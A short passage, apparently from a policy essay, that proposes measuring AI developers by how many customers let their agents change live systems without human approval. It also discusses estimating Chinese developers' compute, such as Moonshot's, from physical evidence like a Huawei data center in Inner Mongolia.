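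Another useful measure would be how many customers let a developer's agents change live systems without human approval. This comes closer than revenue or user numbers to measuring what the agents can do in the world, and developers could ask their largest customers about it.

American rules would not provide the figures missing from Moonshot's row. For Chinese developers, outsiders will probably have to keep relying on estimates from physical evidence such as data centers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. To turn estimates like this into a figure for Moonshot, researchers would also have to learn which companies use each site.
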